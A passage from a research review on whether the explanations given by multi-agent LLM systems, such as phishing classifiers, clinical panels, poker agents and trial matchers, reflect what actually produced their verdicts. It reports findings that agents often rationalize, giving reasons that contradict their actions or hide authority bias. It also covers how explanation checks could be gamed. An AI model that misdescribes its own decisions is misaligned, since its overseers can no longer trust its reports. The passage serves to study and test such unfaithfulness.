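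MedAgentAudit examines only what the agents write and doesn't rerun the system with changes, so it can't establish what caused a verdict. In another case, two specialists looking at a pelvic scan kept answer A, but the manager switched to B, the answer of the agent labelled Radiology. The label may have caused the switch, the radiology agent's argument may have been more convincing, or the manager may have independently favoured B. An investigator could find out more by giving the manager the same reports with the labels swapped.

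The audit can also miss authority bias. If a manager follows the radiology agent because of its title but writes only about the scan, the transcript may look like careful use of the evidence. LLM judges were unreliable when Lu and colleagues asked them to imagine that an agent was absent. Some receivers in Gong and colleagues' study cited the right evidence and then copied a wrong answer.

Zhu and colleagues also report that authority bias rose from 35% at the first round's synthesis to 69% at the third. They interpret this to mean that managers increasingly accept earlier discussion as if someone had checked it. That may be right, but several of the systems stop once the agents agree, so the third round contains a larger share of difficult cases, which could explain some of the increase.

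### What poker agents say, believe and do

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' explanations with facts that a computer can calculate. Six LLMs played poker against each other and against programs with fixed strategies. Before each action, an agent wrote a short explanation and a structured record of its decision. It also scored its opponents from 0 to 1 on traits such as aggressiveness, and updated these scores after each hand.

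An LLM auditor and a set of fixed rules then checked 2,427 decisions. An explanation counted as rationalized if it contradicted the action or the state of the game, gave an implausible reason, or left out relevant beliefs. The LLM auditor put 43% of the explanations in this category and the rules put 21% there. The rates rose as more cards came into play:

| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalized, by LLM auditor | Rationalized, by rules |
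|---|---|---|---|
| Private cards only | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Four shared cards | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 65% | 39% |

The LLM auditor also found more rationalization in high-risk actions (77%) than in others (38%). The rules flagged all 278 high-risk actions, which suggests they may count risk itself as a sign of rationalization. If so, we can learn little about the explanations by comparing the rules' results across risk levels.

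These results are decent evidence that what agents say often fits badly with what they do. Wang and colleagues call an explanation faithful when it is consistent with the action and the game, but a sensible explanation would meet that definition even if the agent bet for a different reason. The auditors were also less reliable on difficult decisions. The rank correlation between their scores and a stricter set of rules was 0.37 to 0.46 when the agent held a weak hand, but only 0.06 to 0.22 when it held a strong one.

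To test whether the agents used their stated beliefs, Wang and colleagues changed one trait score in an opponent's profile, for example from 0.50 to 0.92, and had the agent decide again. Changing the aggressiveness score altered about 25% of the actions on average, but so did rerunning the same decisions with the score unchanged. Wang and colleagues reply that the changes mostly went in the expected direction, whereas random variation should have no direction. But in their results, Qwen3-32B raised the bet about 4 percentage points more often both when they increased the opponent's aggressiveness score and when they decreased it. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the profiles, which the agents had written as their view of their opponents, affected the actions.

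### Predicting the verdict on edited emails

A better test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the system will do when the case changes. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees the case, the output and the explanation, and then says what the system would do with other cases. For some of them, the explanation may not allow any prediction. The measure has two parts:

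- Precision is how often the system does what the reader predicted, among the cases where the explanation allows a prediction.
- Generality is how wide a range of cases the explanation allows the reader to predict.

The summary that ended with "taken together" has very low generality because it doesn't cover what would happen if one of the signs were missing.

A reader might predict well without any explanation, since most people would expect a system to flag an obvious fraud. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the predictor guess twice, first without the explanation and then with it:

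gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two steps with both people and LLMs as predictors.

Suppose the manager explains its verdict on the second invented email by saying that the link decided. The text and link specialists had labelled the email phishing, and the header specialist had labelled it legitimate. A reader who believes the explanation will expect the email to get through if the investigator replaces the link with the supplier's real address. The investigator makes this change and two others, reruns the specialists, and tries two managers. One really does follow the link specialist, and the other counts labels:

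| Edit to the email | New labels (text, link, headers) | Reader's prediction | Manager that follows the link | Manager that counts labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The link becomes the supplier's real address | phishing, legitimate, legitimate | let through | lets through | lets through |
| The text becomes a routine thank-you note | legitimate, phishing, legitimate | flag | flags | lets through |
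| The link becomes the real address and the headers become clearly forged | phishing, legitimate, phishing | let through | lets through | flags |

The obvious test, replacing the link, doesn't distinguish the two managers because the new link also changed the majority. The explanation passes even if the manager only counted labels. The second and third edits show that the false explanation is wrong because they separate the link's effect from the majority's. An investigator should therefore list the other influences that might have decided the verdict and choose edits whose results would differ depending on which influence was responsible.

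These edits test the manager together with the specialists. If the link specialist had kept its phishing label after the first edit, the reader's prediction could have failed even though the manager's explanation was true. To test the manager alone, the investigator should show the reader the specialists' messages and edit those instead of the email. The clerk will probably care more about edits to the email.

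An explanation can help a reader predict the manager's verdicts without describing how the manager decided. If the manager follows the most confident specialist, and that is nearly always the link specialist, then "the link decided" will predict well. It would fail only on the rare emails where another specialist is more confident. A small gain in prediction from reading the explanation may only mean that the reader could already predict the verdicts.

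### When a useful and grounded summary is enough

A developer could reasonably argue that when a clerk makes the decision, the manager's explanation doesn't need to be faithful, as long as it correctly describes the suspicious features of an email and helps her avoid paying a fraudster. She can look at the link, see the swapped letters, and call the supplier on a phone number she already has. It doesn't matter to her whether the link or the number of labels moved the manager's verdict.

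A grounded summary can help an auditor decide whether the evidence justified the verdict, provided that it also includes evidence against the verdict. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing clinicians the distribution of votes, the dissenting reasons and any unresolved contradictions for this purpose. But an auditor can't use the summary to determine whether the system favours agents with impressive titles or treats similar emails differently, because a manager that favoured titles could write the same summary.

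The explanation needed for an appeal also depends on how the appeal works. Suppose the system blocks a genuine invoice from the paper supplier. If a person will review the invoice, the supplier can use a grounded summary to see which points to answer. If the supplier has to fix the problem and resend the invoice, the explanation must name something whose removal would change the verdict. A supplier who replaces an unusual link because the manager's explanation cited it will be blocked again if the text and header specialists still outvote the link specialist.

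A summary that is only useful and grounded isn't enough for debugging. A developer who reads that the link determined the verdict may spend a week improving the link specialist when the fault is that the manager counts labels. The summary may still suggest which part to test first, but the developer should change that part and rerun the system before trying to fix it.

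## Ways of combining specialists that tie the verdict to stated reasons

A developer can design the system so that the specialists' reasons are more likely to explain the verdict, instead of testing afterwards whether they do. The main difficulty is deciding what the manager should read. If it reads only the specialists' messages, it can't recover anything they left out. Letting it read the email as well avoids this problem, but the manager can then reach its verdict without using the messages, in which case the specialists' reasons may not explain it.

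### What a manager can't recover from messages

The first half of this trade-off follows from the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. It concerns mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Write E for the email, M for all the specialists' messages together, and V for the verdict. If the manager sees only the messages, then

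I(E; V) ≤ I(E; M)

The proof splits the information that M and V together carry about E in two ways:

I(E; M) + I(E; V | M) = I(E; V) + I(E; M | V)

The term I(E; V | M) is the information the verdict adds about the email for someone who already knows the messages. It is zero because the manager learned about the email only from the messages. The last term can't be negative, so the verdict can't carry more information about the email than the messages do.

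Suppose that links come in four equally common kinds, that the link is the only evidence, and that the link specialist reports a single word:

| Link | Message | Fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own address | familiar | no |
| A long-standing partner's address | familiar | no |
| The address of the supplier's new invoicing company | unfamiliar | no |
| The supplier's address with two letters swapped | unfamiliar | yes |

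Identifying the kind of link takes two bits, but the specialist's message carries only one. A manager that reads "unfamiliar" can't distinguish the invoicing company from the fraudster, so it will get a quarter of these emails wrong however good its model is. If the specialist adds that two letters are swapped, the manager can get them all right. A rationale can therefore carry information that the label leaves out.

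The inequality limits only how much information about this email the manager can get. The manager can still use background knowledge, such as the fact that fraudsters swap letters. It can also have more information than any one specialist, because M includes all the messages.

Showing the manager the email removes the limit, but then the manager no longer needs the messages. False rationales hardly affected DeepSeek-R1 when it could read the passages itself.

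### Does debate lose the evidence?

*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies the inequality to debates between LLM agents. In his theorem, later rounds can't contain more information about the evidence than earlier ones if the agents share one model, they receive the evidence only once, each round depends only on the round before, and the system combines the agents' outputs symmetrically.

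That much is correct, and it requires only the conditions about the evidence and the rounds. But a step that turns different outputs into the same one does not always lose information, as Shin also claims it does. If two messages report the swapped letters in different words, merging them loses no information about the email.

The theorem assumes that the evidence arrives only once, and Shin excludes systems that supply it again. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a manager that can read the email. The inequality does apply to PhishDebate's judge, which receives only the debate history.

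Shin's experiments measure groundedness, although he calls it faithfulness. His score splits an agent's output into single claims and credits a claim only if a passage in the evidence supports it. He acknowledges that this differs from mutual information. On 300 scientific claims, GPT-4o scored 0.349 without debate. One form of debate kept 88% of the accuracy, but the score fell by 43%. Debate followed by a majority vote scored 0.006, but its output was a verdict of about 30 characters with no reasons, so there was almost nothing to score.

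A protocol in which agents question the reasoning and go back to the evidence at every step scored 0.343. A similar protocol that didn't go back to the evidence scored 0.308, and an ordinary debate scored 0.213. Shin concludes that the result depends on whether the system is cut off from the evidence, not on whether the agents debate. His results point the other way, because not going back to the evidence lowered the questioning protocol's score by only 0.035. Most of the drop in the ordinary debate probably had another cause.

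### Fixed rules over structured findings

A developer can have LLMs report their findings in fixed fields and let an ordinary program reach the verdict. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) does this in VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial:

1. An LLM translates the trial's entry criteria into a logical formula built from small conditions, such as "age at least 18".
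2. An LLM looks up each condition in the patient's record. It marks the value as observed, filled in by a stated policy on missing information, or unresolved.
3. A solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, decides whether the patient is eligible.
4. The solver finds a smallest set of values whose change would reverse the decision. These are the pivotal conditions.
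5. An LLM puts the result into words without changing the decision.

The pivotal conditions come from the same formula as the decision, so changing those conditions in the formula must reverse the decision. This is not guaranteed when an LLM is told to follow a rule. In one test, LLM matchers received verified findings for each condition, with the policy already applied wherever information was missing, but their final decisions agreed with the policy only 71% to 81% of the time.

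Making the decision with a solver didn't reduce accuracy. On 552 patient-trial pairs, VERDICT with GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.900, against 0.884 for the best matcher that used only an LLM. With GPT-5 mini, on 363 pairs from another benchmark, the scores were 0.828 and 0.776.

The most relevant experiment took patients whom a system had rejected and removed the obstacles it had cited. One LLM edited the patient's record, another checked the edit, and the system then ran again. If it had cited everything that stood in the way, the decision should have flipped to eligible. A clinician reviewed a sample of the edits, and the researchers used the results to correct the flip rates:

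| System | Raw flip rate | Corrected rate (95% interval) | Reviewed edits that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 84.3% | 80.9% (56–95%) | 7 of 15 |
| LLM that goes through each criterion, GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 72.7% (65–82%) | 15 of 18 |
| The same, GPT-5 | 59.5% | 67.3% (56–84%) | 13 of 17 |
| TrialGPT, a published LLM matcher | 61.1% | 55.3% (41–61%) | 14 of 16 |
| LLM with a single prompt, asked to list what would have to change | 57.7% | 55.8% (44–67%) | 14 of 16 |
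| LLM with a single prompt | 48.9% | 51.4% (40–68%) | 14 of 18 |
| ZSPM, another published LLM matcher | 26.6% | 24.1% (17–30%) | 16 of 18 |

VERDICT has the highest rate, but its lead over the best LLM matchers is uncertain. Fewer than half of its reviewed edits were valid, and its corrected interval includes the whole interval for the GPT-4.1 matcher in the second row. Its rate is below 100% because an LLM must reread the edited record before the solver can use it, and both the editing and the rereading can go wrong.

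When an LLM matcher's decision didn't flip, the reason it gave could still be true if there was a second obstacle it hadn't mentioned. A flip doesn't prove the reason true either. As with FaithLM, a useful control would be to edit facts that the matcher hadn't cited.

VERDICT needs about three LLM calls per pair, and the solver takes only milliseconds. The bigger drawback is that someone has to supply the rule. Clinical trials come with written entry criteria, but there is no agreed list of criteria for phishing. The developer would have to decide in advance which findings matter, and the program would never receive a finding that the form had no field for. In the example of the email that had the supplier's signature but came from a hotel's domain, the program could detect the mismatch only if the form asked both specialists which organisation the email seems to come from.

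The rule must also cover missing information. VERDICT judged a 65-year-old man eligible for a trial on blood clots in the lung, although his record confirmed only that he was old enough, and it listed twelve items to check at his visit. This matched the reference answer, but the decision depended heavily on how the system treats information missing from the record. Of VERDICT's 59 disagreements with the reference answers on the second benchmark, 31 came from its handling of missing information and only 10 from misreading the criteria.

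### Fixed rules over labels

Having a program count the specialists' labels is simpler. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) studies a panel of three agents that judge whether evidence supports a claim. All three run on GPT-5.5 and see the same evidence, but their instructions make one a skeptic, one an advocate and one a domain expert. They answer independently, read each other's arguments, and answer again. A fixed rule then produces the verdict. If two agents agree that the claim is supported, or that it isn't, their answer wins. If the vote is split, the skeptic can veto the claim, and if it doesn't, the panel abstains.

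This last step doesn't use the rationales, just as in MultiPhishGuard. They may still influence the verdict, because the agents read them before giving their second answer. On one set of Wikipedia claims, accuracy was 83.6% when agents could see the full history of the first round and 78.8% when they couldn't. Something in that history therefore affected accuracy, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the rest of the history. To find out whether a rationale affected a verdict, an investigator would have to alter the rationale after the first round and rerun the second.

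The panel's accuracy on six benchmarks ranged from 4.4 points below a single judge's to 8.5 points above it. The single judge ran on a different model, GPT-5 mini, so these differences don't show whether debate helped. The panel makes six LLM calls per claim.

Because the rule is explicit, anyone can work out what it permits. For example, when the advocate and the domain expert agree, they settle the verdict whatever the skeptic found. But these two agents tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors was 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the benchmark, where 1 would mean that they always failed on the same claims. When they do agree, "two of three agents agreed" accurately describes the last step, but a reader who assumes that the two checks were independent will trust the verdict too much.

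Weighting the votes by confidence might not help. Ji's agents were right about 58% of the time when they gave a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 63% when they gave a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7.

### What a transparent rule leaves open

When an explicit rule combines the specialists' answers, anyone can see how the last step produced the verdict. If the rule is to flag every email whose link has swapped letters, and the link specialist fills in "swapped letters: yes", then that field produced the verdict and nobody needs to ask the manager to explain it.

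But the rule doesn't explain why the specialist filled in "yes". To find that out, an investigator still has to alter the link and rerun the specialist.

Structured fields do make this easier. A short program can check "Swapped letters: yes" against the address, whereas "the link looks suspicious" is too vague to check. A program that detects swapped letters could also replace the specialist for that field, and we would then know what produced the answer. We still wouldn't know this for findings that need an LLM, such as whether a request for payment is unusual for this supplier.

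*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* warns that the formal output may mislead. A solver's trace proves only what follows from the encoded findings, but because it looks like a proof, a reviewer may check those findings less carefully. A clinician compared VERDICT's rationales with ZSPM's in 16 cases, preferring VERDICT's in 13 and calling the other three ties. This is good evidence that VERDICT's rationales are useful to read, but also a reason to take the warning seriously, because people will probably trust them.

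### Letting an LLM read the rationales

The best argument for an LLM manager is that it can be more accurate than a count of labels, which ignores most of what the specialists write. In the exclusive-or example from Zhang, Lu and colleagues, a summarizer that reads both proposers' reports is always right. A majority vote among the two reports and the summarizer's own signal would be right only 45% of the time. When the proposers agree, the summarizer's signal is correct, but the proposers decide the vote and match that signal only half the time, by chance. When they disagree, the summarizer's signal decides the vote and is wrong. The hotel email is a more realistic case. Both specialists would label it legitimate, so a rule that used only their labels could not flag it without also flagging harmless emails, but a manager that read both rationales might notice the mismatch.

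An LLM that reads the agents' reasoning doesn't always do better than a majority vote. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining agents' answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions. In four multi-agent systems, the average accuracy of an ordinary LLM judge that read the agents' full reasoning ranged from 1.1 points below that of a majority vote to 0.1 points above it.

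Their own method, AgentAuditor, has the LLM look only at the places where the agents' reasoning diverges:

1. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, which produces a tree. Agents share a path for as long as they agree.
2. At each fork, it gives an LLM auditor the steps that the agents share and the next few steps on each branch.
3. The auditor picks the branch with the better facts, logic and assumptions, and the process continues along that branch.
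4. Optionally, the system keeps several branches alive. If these end in different answers, the auditor compares them again or solves the problem itself. Otherwise, the system falls back on the answer with the most support.

In one example, the auditor rejected one branch that had mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes and another that had added a person called Kate who wasn't in the problem. On average, AgentAuditor was 2.7 to 3.6 points more accurate than a majority vote. The advantage was smaller with Qwen-7B, a stronger model, at 0.4 to 0.7 points on school arithmetic.

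AgentAuditor's advantage over the ordinary judge is largest when the majority is wrong and a minority is right. On arithmetic problems of this kind, AgentAuditor chose the right answer 65% of the time and the judge 7%. When the majority was right, the figures were 97% and 90%. The judge's figures are hard to reconcile with the main results. If the majority was right about as often as in those results, the judge's overall accuracy could have been only about 76%, but it was reported as about 83%. The two comparisons may have used different samples.

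AgentAuditor used about 970 tokens per question to combine the answers, compared with about 1,760 for the ordinary judge. A vote uses none.

These results concern accuracy. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the auditor's choices depended on the errors it pointed out, but their design makes this easier to test. An investigator can correct one faulty step, present the same fork again, and see whether the auditor changes its choice. The test should also vary the number of agents behind each branch, because the auditor may receive that number. If the system solved the problem itself or fell back on the majority, the comparison of branches didn't determine the answer.

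AgentAuditor would need changes before it could combine specialists that see different evidence. Its agents all work on the same problem, so a fork in their reasoning usually marks a disagreement. A text specialist that writes about a deadline and a link specialist that writes about an address diverge at the first sentence without contradicting each other. The system would have to look for claims that can't both be true, or that are suspicious only in combination.

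### Training the manager and checking its explanations

A developer can also keep an LLM manager and try to make its explanations more faithful. For example, the developer can train the manager for counterfactual simulatability by rewarding it when another model can use its explanation to predict the manager's verdicts on edited emails. Pres and colleagues' proposal to train models for self-consistency has a similar aim.

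Such training might teach the manager to describe its behaviour more accurately, or it might change the manager's behaviour to match its descriptions. Either would help the clerk. But the manager could also learn to give explanations that predict well only for the kinds of edit used in training. The developer should therefore test it on other kinds, including edits that separate the effect of the link from that of the majority. The training would also take a lot of compute, because every explanation requires several more runs of the manager, and it would not change the specialists' rationales.

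Yang and colleagues trained their auditor to make better choices, using forks where one branch led to the right answer and another to a wrong one. They varied which branch had more agents behind it, so that the auditor couldn't succeed by following the majority. This is a sensible way to reduce the majority's influence. But the auditor was rewarded for choosing the right branch, whatever its reasons, so the training gives little basis for expecting it to describe those reasons correctly.

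The system can test each explanation before anyone reads it, without any training. Suppose the manager sees only the specialists' messages and explains that the swapped letters decided its verdict. The system removes that finding from the link specialist's message and runs the manager again. If the verdict stays the same, the explanation shouldn't go out as written. This test takes one more call to the manager, or several if its output varies. When the explanation cites several findings, the system should remove them all together, because either the text or the link alone might be enough for a phishing verdict. It should also run the manager on only the cited findings, to see whether they are enough to produce the verdict.

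Checking an explanation against the original evidence takes more work. VERDICT needed one LLM to edit the record and another to check the edit before rerunning the system, and a clinician still judged about a fifth of the sampled edits invalid. Asking the manager what would change its verdict takes much less work but is not a good substitute. When the single-prompt matcher in VERDICT was asked to list what would change its verdict, its raw flip rate rose only from 48.9% to 57.7%.

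If an explanation fails and the manager keeps writing new ones until one passes, the process will select for findings whose removal happens to change the verdict, just as FaithLM's search selected for explanations whose opposites were persuasive. It would be more honest to tell the clerk that the cited finding didn't decide the verdict and show her the specialists' labels and findings instead.
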